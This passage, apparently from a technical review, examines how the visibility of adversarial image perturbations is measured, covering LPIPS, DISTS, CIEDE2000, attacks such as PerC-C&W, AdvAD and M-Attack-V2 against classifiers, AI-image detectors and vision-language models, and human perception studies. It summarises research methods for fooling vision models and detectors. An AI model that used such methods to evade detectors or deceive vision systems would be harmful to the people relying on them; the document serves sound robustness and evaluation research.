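Network features can capture changes that a pixel norm measures poorly. Shifting a detailed image sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 norm even though the image looks almost the same. Laidlaw and colleagues note that L2 disagrees with human vision on such shifts and on blurring.

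DISTS also uses network features but is less sensitive to changes in texture. For each feature, it compares the two images' overall averages, which reflect texture, and computes the covariance between the images, which reflects structure. It combines these using fractions like those in SSIM. Replacing one patch of grass with another changes nearly every pixel but barely changes the feature averages, so the distance can stay small. DISTS also smooths the features to reduce the effect of small shifts (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*). A DISTS of 0 means the images are identical.

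### CIEDE2000: comparing colours

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours. It first converts red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses CIELAB because distances in it follow perceived colour differences. CIEDE2000 corrects some of the remaining errors by dividing the differences in lightness, colour strength and hue by separate factors:

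$$\Delta E \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L}{S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C}{S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H}{S_H}\right)^2}$$

The factor $S_C$ is 1 for greys and rises by 0.045 for each unit of colour strength. A difference of 3 in colour strength therefore counts as 3 near grey but only 0.8 in a vivid colour with a strength of 60. The full formula has another term, which matters mainly for blues.

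*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which introduced ALMA, gives a rule of thumb for CIEDE2000 colour differences. Differences below 1 are imperceptible, those between 1 and 2 are visible on close examination, and those between 2 and 10 are visible at a glance. ALMA can minimise CIEDE2000 or LPIPS directly, as well as the L1 and L2 norms.

CIEDE2000 compares one pixel with another and ignores their surroundings, so it doesn't account for texture masking. To score a whole image, researchers take the square root of the summed squares of the pixel differences, as in an L2 norm, and call the result C2.

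### Attacks that minimise colour distance

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, replaced the norm in the Carlini–Wagner attack with C2, a perceptual colour distance. Their attack, PerC-C&W, still searches for the weight that balances keeping the change small against producing a wrong label. A second attack, PerC-AL, avoids this search by alternating between steps that push towards a wrong label and steps that reduce the colour distance.

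The table shows some of their results for attacks that succeeded on every image. I-FGSM repeatedly applies the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. The iteration counts for Carlini–Wagner and PerC-C&W give the number of weights tried and the number of steps taken for each weight.

| Attack | Iterations | L2 | L∞, in grey levels | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | not given | 1.94 | 1.02 | 255.92 |
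| Carlini–Wagner | 9 × 1,000 | 0.41 | 3.74 | 54.17 |
| DDN | 300 | 0.33 | 4.08 | 47.58 |
| PerC-C&W | 5 × 200 | 0.90 | 6.71 | 51.35 |
| PerC-C&W | 9 × 1,000 | 0.56 | 6.58 | 33.00 |

With the largest search, PerC-C&W's perturbations had a 37% larger L2 norm and a 76% larger L∞ norm than Carlini–Wagner's, but a 39% smaller colour distance. I-FGSM had by far the smallest L∞ norm and the largest colour distance, because it makes small changes almost everywhere.

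An efficient search for a small L2 norm also reduces colour distance. DDN used 300 iterations and no colour information, yet it had a lower C2 than PerC-C&W with 1,000 iterations. PerC-C&W had a clear lead only with the 9,000-iteration search.

The reported norms are consistent with images of about 299 × 299 pixels. At that size, a C2 of 54.17 corresponds to a root-mean-square colour difference of 0.18 per pixel, and 33.00 to 0.11. Even I-FGSM's figure is only 0.86. By the rule of thumb, all these averages are below the visible range, so the lower C2 doesn't prove that PerC-C&W made a visible change invisible. Individual pixels may exceed the threshold, though, and a rule for comparing two colours may not apply to fine noise.

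The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that this approach also gives more confident errors and better transfer without making the perturbations easier to see.

A lower colour distance can come with a worse score on another measure. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) tested PerC-AL and its own attack, SSAH, on ImageNet. SSAH confines most of its changes to fine detail. The last column measures distortion in the smooth, large-scale parts of the image.

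| Attack | Success rate | C2 | Large-scale distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 152.51 | 0.67 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 90.62 | 1.59 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 124.32 | 0.06 |

PerC-AL had the best colour score but the worst large-scale distortion. Each of the two newer attacks scored best on the measure that matched its design.

Attacks can also directly avoid changing smooth regions, where changes are easiest to see. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* does this while limiting colour distance in CIELAB.

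### AdvAD: a small norm without a visual measure

Li, He and colleagues (2025) designed their attack, AdvAD, to be imperceptible without minimising any visual measure. It borrows the structure of a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. Diffusion models normally use a trained network to estimate the noise at each step, but AdvAD sets the noise directly and doesn't need that network.

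AdvAD mixes the original image with known random noise. Removing exactly that noise, step by step, would restore the original. The attack instead alters the noise slightly at each step, using gradients from the attacked classifier, so the process ends at

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \sum_t \lambda_t\,\delta_t$$

where $\delta_t$ is the alteration at step $t$ and the weights $\lambda_t$ come from the diffusion schedule. AdvAD clips every $\delta_t$ so that the total stays within an L∞ budget.

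AdvAD's alterations shrink once the attack is working. The attack follows the gradient of $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The gradient with respect to that class's score has size exactly $p$, so before clipping it is 90 times weaker when $p$ is 0.01 than when $p$ is 0.9. The gradient of the usual training loss instead grows as the correct class becomes less likely.

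Li and colleagues report that their attack, AdvAD, had an average success rate of 99.9% across four ImageNet classifiers, with an L2 norm of 1.34 and an SSIM of 0.9971. Its success rate was 17.3 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks designed to be imperceptible, and its L2 norm was 0.97 lower. AdvAD rounds its images to whole grey levels, so these results apply to images that an attacker could save.

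AdvAD's reported PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is 49.74. PSNR expresses the root-mean-square change on a logarithmic scale, and this value corresponds to about 0.83 grey levels per channel. For random noise of that size, the SSIM formula gives about 0.99 even on a perfectly smooth patch. AdvAD's high SSIM therefore adds little information beyond its norm.

The norm of AdvAD's perturbations is not close to the smallest possible. The changes in Bonnet and colleagues' saved images averaged 0.21 grey levels per channel, and AdvAD's were about four times as large, although the networks and images differed.

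### How the scores change with the budget

The RAID dataset shows how SSIM and LPIPS change when attacks use larger budgets. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built it to test detectors of AI-generated images. They attacked each of 24,000 images, 19,200 of them AI-generated, with three methods at L∞ budgets of 8, 16 and 32 grey levels, producing 216,000 adversarial images. Every attack targeted seven detectors at once so that the perturbations would transfer to other detectors.

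The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each measure. The last column comes from a smaller test with PGD on 1,000 images, in which the attack had no access to the detector being tested. Success here is the percentage fall in AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI-generated image above a random real one.

| L∞ budget | LPIPS | SSIM | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 ± 0.07 | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 64.8% |
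| 16/255 | 0.24 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 78.7% |
| 32/255 | 0.40 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 86.8% |

Neither LPIPS nor SSIM changes in proportion to the budget. Mean LPIPS rose by a factor of 2.7 when the budget doubled from 8 to 16 levels, but by a factor of only 1.7 when the budget doubled again to 32. The last doubling added about 8 percentage points to attack success and lowered SSIM by 0.16.

Measured distortion also varied widely between images at the same budget. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS was nearly as large as its mean. Differences in texture probably explain part of this, since the SSIM formula gives values from 0.48 to 0.97 for noise of this size, depending on the patch.

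These perturbations score much worse than ones designed to be small. For comparison, the untargeted Latent Geometric Chords attack had an average SSIM above 0.99.

### Limiting the largest change in an L1 attack

An L1 budget limits the total change but lets an attack concentrate it in a few channels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested the effect of also capping the change to each channel. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they kept the L1 budget at 20 on the 0–1 scale. Without a cap, an attack could use the whole budget on 20 channels by changing each one across its full range. With a cap of 4/255, it would have to change at least 1,275 channels to use the whole budget.

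They also kept the same network, attack objective, 100 optimisation steps and 766 correctly classified images. The attack enforced the cap at every step, so it could move the change to other channels instead of losing it. For each attack, they chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the original success rate.

| Attack and cap | Success, without and with cap | Median LPIPS, without and with cap | Fall in LPIPS |
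|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1, 4/255 | 89.43%, 85.51% | 0.0155, 0.0049 | 68% |
| SLIDE, 8/255 | 86.55%, 83.68% | 0.00975, 0.00725 | 26% |
| FMN-L1, 8/255 | 90.08%, 88.64% | 0.00410, 0.00254 | 38% |

DISTS fell by 62%, 18% and 33% respectively. The medians cover only successful attacks, and the cap changed which attacks succeeded, so Shirian and colleagues also compared the images on which an attack succeeded both with and without the cap. On these images, LPIPS and DISTS still fell for all three attacks.

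The 68% figure applies only to APGD-L1, which had the highest LPIPS before capping. For this network, switching to FMN-L1 without a cap lowered LPIPS more than capping APGD-L1 did, and FMN-L1 also fooled the network more often than the capped APGD-L1.

The fixed budget also didn't guarantee that the perturbations had equal L1 norms, because an attack need not use all of it. Shirian and colleagues matched the norms in a separate test, but compared how the changes were distributed, not LPIPS. With the cap, APGD-L1's median largest change fell from about 117 grey levels to 4, and their measure of how many channels effectively shared the change rose from 215 to 1,770.

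That measure is the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm. At equal L1, the rise from 215 to 1,770 means the L2 norm fell by about 65%. LPIPS fell by a similar amount, so this result is good evidence against using L1 alone, but it doesn't show that LPIPS reflects a difference that L2 would not.

### How well LPIPS matches what viewers report

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 image pairs. Each pair contained a photograph from one of 100 ImageNet classes and an adversarial version. Online participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the other image for a second, and said whether the two were the same or different. When the images were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

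The study covered seven types of attack, including L2 and L∞ attacks, spatial distortions and recolouring, each at three budgets. For each attack, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS of its image pairs with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet features. Even LPIPS computed from an untrained network correlated better with the answers than L2 did.

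This is strong evidence that LPIPS can rank kinds of attack by visibility. But averaging removes the differences between individual images, so the averages don't show how well LPIPS works for a single image. Suppose that within each attack, viewers notice changes only in images with large smooth areas, and LPIPS doesn't reflect this. Average LPIPS and average visibility could still correlate almost perfectly across attacks, even though a single image's LPIPS would be a poor guide to whether people notice its perturbation.

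Two further attacks in the study show that image changes held to the same LPIPS limit can differ in visibility. Both attacks search for a misclassified image within the limit. PPGD adapts PGD to this limit, while LPA adds a penalty when the image exceeds it. The success rates were measured against networks trained to resist each attack.

| LPIPS budget | PPGD: called different | PPGD: success | LPA: called different | LPA: success |
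|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7% | 47.9% | 14% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% | 27% | 98.4% |
| 1 | 25% | 91.8% | 45% | 100% |

At an LPIPS budget of 0.5, participants called LPA's pairs different three times as often as PPGD's. PPGD may have stayed further below the budget, or LPA may have found changes that people notice more easily than their LPIPS would suggest. Either way, this budget alone isn't enough to predict how often people will notice a change.

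### Fooling the measures themselves

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so small perturbations can fool it too. Ghildyal and Liu took sets of images, each containing a reference and two distorted versions of it, and kept 12,227 sets in which every participant had chosen the same version as closer to the reference. They then perturbed that version until the measure ranked it as farther from the reference than the other version.

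For example, to reverse the ranking of two versions with LPIPS distances of 0.2 and 0.4, the attack has to raise the first distance above 0.4. In one reported case, PGD reversed the ranking with a root-mean-square change of 2.1 grey levels. Every measure tested was vulnerable, including older ones that don't use neural networks. Slightly warping an image to fool LPIPS also fooled other measures.

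These attacks make the LPIPS score too high for an image that still looks close to the reference. An attacker who wants a visible change to count as invisible needs the opposite error, a low score for a change that people notice. Ghildyal and Liu's test doesn't measure how often that error happens, but it shows that a deliberate search can find cases where LPIPS and human judgement disagree. An attack that minimises LPIPS may find such cases without being designed to.

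A lower score shows only that, by this measure, the altered image is closer to the original than one with a higher score from the same version of the measure. Shirian and colleagues describe their results in these terms and say the results don't establish that people can't see the changes. Eddoubi and colleagues likewise decline to call the RAID perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255. To claim that people can't see a change, a researcher needs a threshold based on viewers' responses to that kind of perturbation, or a direct test of the images.

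## Human studies: when people notice a perturbation

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested when people notice a perturbation. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a 299×299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation, and submitted the image when it first looked different from the original. Psychologists call this smallest visible change the just-noticeable difference.

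Participants did this for ten kinds of change on each photograph. Eight were hand-designed and altered one, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 channel values, and each key press moved every affected value by one more grey level. Dark values rose and bright values fell, so none reached the end of its range. A participant who still saw nothing at 128 levels could give up. For the other two kinds, each key press scaled up a perturbation that the one-step attack or PGD had produced against Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier.

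In four extra trials that checked attention, the image stayed the same until step 20, when it suddenly became very noisy. Sen and colleagues excluded anyone who submitted before step 18 or after step 22 in any of these trials, which left 42 people. This removed participants who weren't looking and those who reported a change before there was one.

### Equal norms should give equal thresholds

If a norm measured visibility, every just-noticeable version of a photograph would have the same norm. The threshold could differ between the panda and the cat, but not between two kinds of change to the same cat. When $s$ channel values each move by $a$ grey levels, the norm is

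$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

The L∞ norm equals $a$, so people should notice every kind of change at the same number of levels, however many channels it affects. For the other norms, the threshold $a$ should fall as $s$ rises. Two changes with the same $s$ should have the same threshold whatever the exponent $p$, so one comparison can test all these norms at once.

The table gives some of the median thresholds.

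| Photograph | Change | Channel values changed | Threshold, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 × 12 pixel rectangle, all colours | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | 101 × 101 pixel square, all colours | 30,603 | 12 |
| Cat | Random pixels, red only | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Eyes, red only | 288 | 37 |
| Panda | Random pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | Random pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 |
| Panda | 101 × 101 pixel square, all colours | 30,603 | 6 |
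| Panda | Whole image, all colours | 268,203 | 9.5 |

The first two rows contradict L∞, which predicts equal thresholds. They also contradict L2, but in the opposite direction. On the 0–255 scale, the L2 norm at the threshold is about 594 for the small rectangle and 2,099 for the large square. People are more sensitive to the size of the changed area than L∞ implies, and less sensitive than L2 implies. The two thresholds would agree if

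$$35 \times 288^{1/p} = 12 \times 30603^{1/p}, \qquad p = \frac{\ln(30603/288)}{\ln(35/12)} \approx 4.4$$

People noticed a change to the cat's eyes at 37 levels, but a change to randomly scattered pixels only at 62. Both changes affect 288 red values, so they have identical norms at any given level, and no choice of exponent can explain the difference. Sen and colleagues had expected this result because people look at eyes. Colour also affects visibility. On the panda, changing all three channels of 96 pixels was visible at about half the level needed when only the red channel of 288 pixels changed.

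In the last two rows, the change to the whole image was, surprisingly, harder to see than the change to about a ninth of it. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the panda's black and white fur. The whole-image change had no such edges, and it raised dark values and lowered bright ones, so it mostly reduced the contrast.

Chance is a poor explanation for any of these four differences. The least statistically significant had a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that if people's thresholds were really the same, about 2 in 10,000 such experiments would show a difference at least as large.

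### The best-fitting norm is still a poor fit

Sen and colleagues then looked for the measure that varied least across all the just-noticeable images. The L3 norm varied less than the other norms, SSIM, a distance between the images' histograms and a distance between their Inception V3 features. For the cat's rectangle and square, the L3 thresholds are about 231 and 375, which differ by a factor of 1.6, compared with 2.9 for L∞ and 3.5 for L2.

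In a second analysis of the same data, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020, *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*) divided the largest median threshold among the ten kinds of change by the smallest. This ratio would be 1 for a measure that matched perception.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
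| L∞ | 14.0 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |

L3 was best on two photographs and L∞ on the third, but even their ratios were far above 1. The SSIM ratios were so large partly because two of the ten changes affected only a single red value, which hardly alters a score averaged over the whole image. About half the participants never noticed those two changes, even at 128 levels, and the medians exclude them. When Sen and colleagues included these participants by using the first quartile instead of the median, the L3 ratios ranged from 5.7 to 20.3.

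The feature distance was a poor measure of visibility. On the macaw, just-noticeable images had a median distance of 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6 for PGD. PGD was designed to change the output of Inception V3, which also supplied the features, so it could be expected to produce a large distance even when people barely saw the change. The experiment didn't include LPIPS.

### Where an 8/255 budget goes wrong

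Sen and colleagues found that an L∞ budget of 8/255 can exclude changes that people miss and allow changes that they see. When they altered the small rectangle on the cat photograph, Inception V3 began to label the animal a lynx at 20 grey levels, but the typical viewer did not notice the change until 35. A defender who considers only perturbations of up to 8 levels would overlook this attack. On the panda photograph, the typical viewer noticed the one-step perturbation at 4 levels, half the permitted size.

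Changing the limit can't fix both errors. Raising it to allow the cat's rectangle would also allow even more visible noise on the panda, and lowering it to 3 levels would exclude even more changes that nobody notices.

Results from three photographs can refute the claim that one norm works for every image, but they can't establish typical thresholds. The participants also knew that a change was coming and could return to the original whenever they liked, which a real inspector may not be able to do. Each key press replaced one image with the next in the same place, so altered pixels may have flickered, which would make them easier to spot than in two images seen separately. Sen and colleagues say their experiment can't identify the correct measure of visibility.

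### Detection rates at fixed budgets

Other researchers set the perturbation budget and count how many people notice the change. In the largest of three recent tests, reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), 330 people each viewed 50 bird images one at a time and said whether each was perturbed. The images were ten photographs, each shown in its original form and with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of an original image, a strong perturbation and a weak one.

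Participants almost always missed the weakest perturbations. They detected most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that defenders should pay more attention to small perturbation budgets, because an untrained operator can often see that something is wrong with an image at 8/255.

In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested perturbations of face photographs that are meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face. The budgets are the same L∞ limits, even though the target isn't a classifier. For each budget, 26 volunteers saw 30 originals side by side with their perturbed versions. They could answer that the first image was perturbed, the second was, or the two were the same.

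Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a third test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, which presents M-Attack-V2, an attack that transfers perturbations to models that answer questions about pictures. They showed people 25 perturbed and 25 original images in random order, asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean", and averaged the results over ten groups of users.

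| Test | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka: single images | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
| Xu and colleagues: side-by-side pairs | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues: single images | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |

The detection rate rises with the budget in every row. But the first test's rate at 8/255 is about three times the last test's rate at the same budget, and is also higher than the last test's rate at 16/255. Differences in the attacks and photographs could account for some of this. The tasks also differed in ways that change the rates even when people see equally well.

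### How false alarms change a detection rate

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of original images that people wrongly call perturbed. Someone who calls every image perturbed detects 100% of the perturbations. In the M-Attack-V2 test, the false-alarm rate was 2% at 16/255 and 6.9% at 8/255. These participants were cautious about calling an image perturbed, and cautious people don't report many of the changes they half suspect.

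Psychologists separate caution from eyesight with a standard model. Each image gives the viewer an impression of how odd it looks, and perturbed images look odder on average. The viewer answers "perturbed" when the impression passes a personal cut-off. If the impressions of original and perturbed images follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

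$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.02)\approx-2.05$. A $d'$ of 0 means viewers can't tell the images apart. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but not $d'$.

The table applies this model to the M-Attack-V2 results. The last two columns estimate how the same viewers would have scored with a looser cut-off and in a test where they had to pick the perturbed image from a pair.

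| Budget | Detected | False alarms | $d'$ | Detected, if false alarms were 20% | Correct, choosing from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 52% | 73% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 84% | 90% |

The detection rate at 16/255 could thus have been 42%, 84% or 90% with no change in what people saw. These conversions are rough because they treat averages over many people and images as if they came from one viewer. Still, they undercut the way Zhao and colleagues present their result, as 58% of the perturbed images passing a human check, because that share depends on how readily people report a suspicion. Far fewer images might pass if there were no penalty for false alarms.

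Participants in the bird survey had more reason to answer "perturbed". Four in five of their images were perturbed, and the examples had taught them what to look for. They also saw each photograph in five versions, so they may have compared versions from memory. But they called nearly all the 1/255 images unperturbed, so they can't have been answering "perturbed" indiscriminately, and the high rate at 8/255 must be largely due to something they could see.

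### Side-by-side pairs and the option to answer "the same"

People who see both images at once don't have to remember the original, so they should find small changes more easily. But the 35% at 4/255 in the face test is hard to interpret, because participants could also answer that the images were the same, which was always wrong.

Xu and colleagues treat this result as chance, since someone who picks one of three answers at random is right a third of the time. But a person who sees no difference would naturally answer "the same", and anyone who always gave that answer would score 0%. Suppose people answered "the same" for half the pairs, chose the perturbed image for 35% and chose the original for 15%. They would have been right in 70% of the cases where they named an image, well above the 50% expected from guessing. If they had chosen each image for 35% of the pairs, there would be no sign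 that they saw a difference. Xu and colleagues report only the total share of wrong answers, which would be 65% in both cases.

The results at larger budgets are more reliable. At 16/255, people picked out the perturbed image in 88.3% of pairs, a rate that no pattern of guessing would produce.

### Four attacks with the same L∞ budget

Zhao and colleagues also compared M-Attack-V2 with three other attacks at 16/255. Ten participants saw 40 images, ten from each attack. All 40 were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed.

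| Attack | Share of its images chosen |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

The average had to be 50%, because everyone chose 20 of 40 images. The figures therefore rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice any one of them. If a fifth attack with much more obvious noise had replaced M-Attack, the share for M-Attack-V2 would probably have fallen, even with the same images. M-Attack-V2 scored 32% here and 42% in the test with original images, but neither figure can be used to check the other.

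The result is useful as a ranking. AnyAttack was clearly more visible than the two versions of M-Attack, though all had the same L∞ limit. This may be partly because they used different amounts of that limit. If the L2 figures in the paper are averages per channel, as their size suggests, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA changed each value by about 15 grey levels and the two M-Attacks by 9 to 11. But this doesn't explain why people chose AnyAttack's images so much more often than SSA-CWA's, since SSA-CWA had the slightly larger L2 norm. The two-point gap between the M-Attacks is too small to be meaningful with ten participants.

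### Testing a claim that nobody can see the change

A fairer test would show people an original and its perturbed version in random order and ask them to choose the perturbed one. Someone who sees no difference would be right 50% of the time on average, and reluctance to call an image perturbed wouldn't affect the score. If the test has to use single images, it should include originals, not tell participants what share of the images they make up, and report how often people mistake them for perturbed images. Both designs need attention checks like those of Sen and colleagues, because random clicking can make a visible perturbation look invisible.

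The test also needs enough answers. A score near 50% supports a claim of invisibility only if its margin of error excludes scores that would matter, say 55%. With 100 independent answers, the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 55% or more. Xu and colleagues collected 780 answers for each budget, which would give a margin of about 3.5 points if the answers were independent. The actual margin would be wider, since each person gave 30 of them.

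All these participants knew they were looking for perturbations. People scrolling through photographs for some other reason would probably notice fewer, so the rates are likely too high for casual viewing. They may be too low for an inspector who can zoom in or has seen many adversarial images.

### Are the smallest perturbations already below the threshold?

The macaw experiment allows a rough comparison with the geometric attacks. Along the PGD direction, the median threshold was an L2 norm of 1,049 on the 0–255 scale. Dividing by the square root of the number of channel values gives the average change:

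$$\frac{1049}{\sqrt{299\times299\times3}} = \frac{1049}{517.9} \approx 2.0 \text{ grey levels}$$

SuperDeepFool's median perturbation averaged about 0.06 grey levels (about 3% of the macaw threshold) on an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 and about 0.5 (26%) on an adversarially trained one. DeepFool's larger perturbations, at 0.2 and 0.9 levels, were already below that threshold.

On the ordinary network, replacing DeepFool with SuperDeepFool probably made no visible difference, because it shrank the perturbation from about a tenth of the visibility threshold to about a thirtieth. Shrinking the norm further would give a better estimate of the boundary distance, but would probably not make the noise any less visible. On the adversarially trained network, the perturbation is close enough to the threshold that shrinking it might still make it harder to see in some images or for some viewers.

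An average can be small even when a few values change a lot, but the other thresholds suggest that this isn't a serious problem here. On the 0–255 scale, the perturbation for the adversarially trained network has an L2 norm of about 204. If it were confined to 288 channel values and spread evenly among them, each would change by 12 levels, while the lowest threshold in the earlier table for a change of that kind is 31. If it were spread evenly over 30,603 values, each would change by 1.2 levels, while the thresholds are 6 and 12.

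The comparison is rough. The macaw threshold comes from one photograph and one PGD perturbation, made against a different network. On the same photograph, people didn't notice the contrast-reducing change until it averaged 8.5 levels, so the threshold depends heavily on the pattern. Nobody in the experiment saw a minimum-norm perturbation. The macaw threshold is also a median, so about half the participants noticed the change at or below that size. SuperDeepFool's figures are medians over many images, some of which needed larger perturbations.

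Rounding pixel values when an image is saved can also erase a perturbation that averages 0.06 levels. But the smallest perturbations that survived saving on ordinary ImageNet networks averaged only about 0.2 levels, a tenth of the macaw threshold. Transfer attacks tend to use all of an 8/255 budget, and a perturbation that does so can average up to 8 levels, four times the threshold.

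## Human studies: when people no longer see the original object

Benchmarks that use a norm budget rely on the assumption that no permitted change alters what the image shows. If a perturbation within the budget makes a horse look like a dog to people, the benchmark still counts a model's answer of "dog" as an error. Researchers measure how often this happens by asking people to name the object.

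### A small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small norm is necessary and sufficient for similarity, as norm budgets assume. It is necessary if every image that looks like the original lies within the budget, and sufficient if every image within the budget looks like the original.

An image change doesn't need a small norm for people to still see the same object. After a slight rotation or shift, they still see the same dog or horse. In two examples on 32 × 32 images, such a change altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 channel values and had an L2 norm of at least 15.83, more than 30 times the customary budget of 0.5.

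To test whether a small norm is enough to ensure that people still see the original object, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people in the United States to label 25 images each, choosing from ten labels. Each person saw one of three sets: original images, adversarial examples meant to look unchanged, or images with perturbations of about the same norm that were meant to mislead both people and the network.

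For L0, a team member edited 75 MNIST digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average. For L2 and L∞, the researchers used gradient-based attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They aimed for high SSIM in images meant to look unchanged and low SSIM in images meant to mislead people. The table shows how often people chose the original label.

| Size of the change | Originals | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people |
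|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels on average, MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6, CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns show that a norm limit of these sizes does not guarantee that an image stays similar to the original. People rated their certainty about the edited digits at 4.2 out of 5 on average, so most of them clearly saw a different digit. Their certainty fell to about 3 on the misleading CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that many of the objects had become unclear.

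The CIFAR-10 perturbations were much larger than today's usual limits. An L2 norm of 6 is 12 times the usual 0.5, and an L∞ norm of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the usual 8. Sharif and colleagues took the 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues' work on rescaled images. They acknowledge that a lower limit might be sufficient, so their study does not show whether people would still see the original object at 8/255.

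SSIM has a similar weakness. In one example, photographs of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it had an SSIM of only 0.77.

### Images at 8/255 that fool people too

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. They first trained a very robust classifier on 500 million image samples, most of them synthetic. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, was 73.71%, a record in 2024. The previous record was 71.07%.

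The classifier mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. About 632 of these presumably needed no perturbation, since it also mislabels 6.32% of the original images.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629 images and rated their confidence as low or high. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

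The three people labelled an average of about 64% of the attacked images correctly, or roughly 1,675 of them. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 images right:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.5\%$$

They then removed the invalid images and recalculated both scores.

| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images after removing invalid ones |
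|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that classifiers are closer to human performance than researchers had thought, which is true if the earlier comparison was with a perfect score of 100%. But removing the invalid images raises both the classifier's score and people's score by about 6 points, so the gap between them stays at about 17 points.

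They also predicted how far larger models and more data could raise the classifier's accuracy. They trained models of many sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. With unlimited parameters and perfect training data, the loss falls to $E = 0.48$. Their formula for converting loss to accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, then gives an accuracy of about 90%.

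The agreement with the human estimate is only weak support for their explanation that invalid images cause the limit, because the prediction extends far beyond any model they trained. Their other formula has a minimum loss of 0.52, which becomes 87% under the same conversion.

### How reliable is the 90% estimate?

The assumption about the other 7,371 images probably makes the estimate too high. In Sharif and colleagues' study, people gave the expected label to only 91% to 93% of original CIFAR-10 images, all of which a network had classified correctly. If people got 92% of the 7,371 images right, their overall accuracy would be about 85%. Bartoldson's team members knew the dataset well and would probably have done better.

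Nobody checked whether the 7,371 images included invalid ones. If an attack made a cat look like a dog to people but the classifier still labeled the image "cat", the benchmark would count that label as correct. Because invalid images were removed only from the classifier's failures, its revised score may be higher than it would be after a full check.

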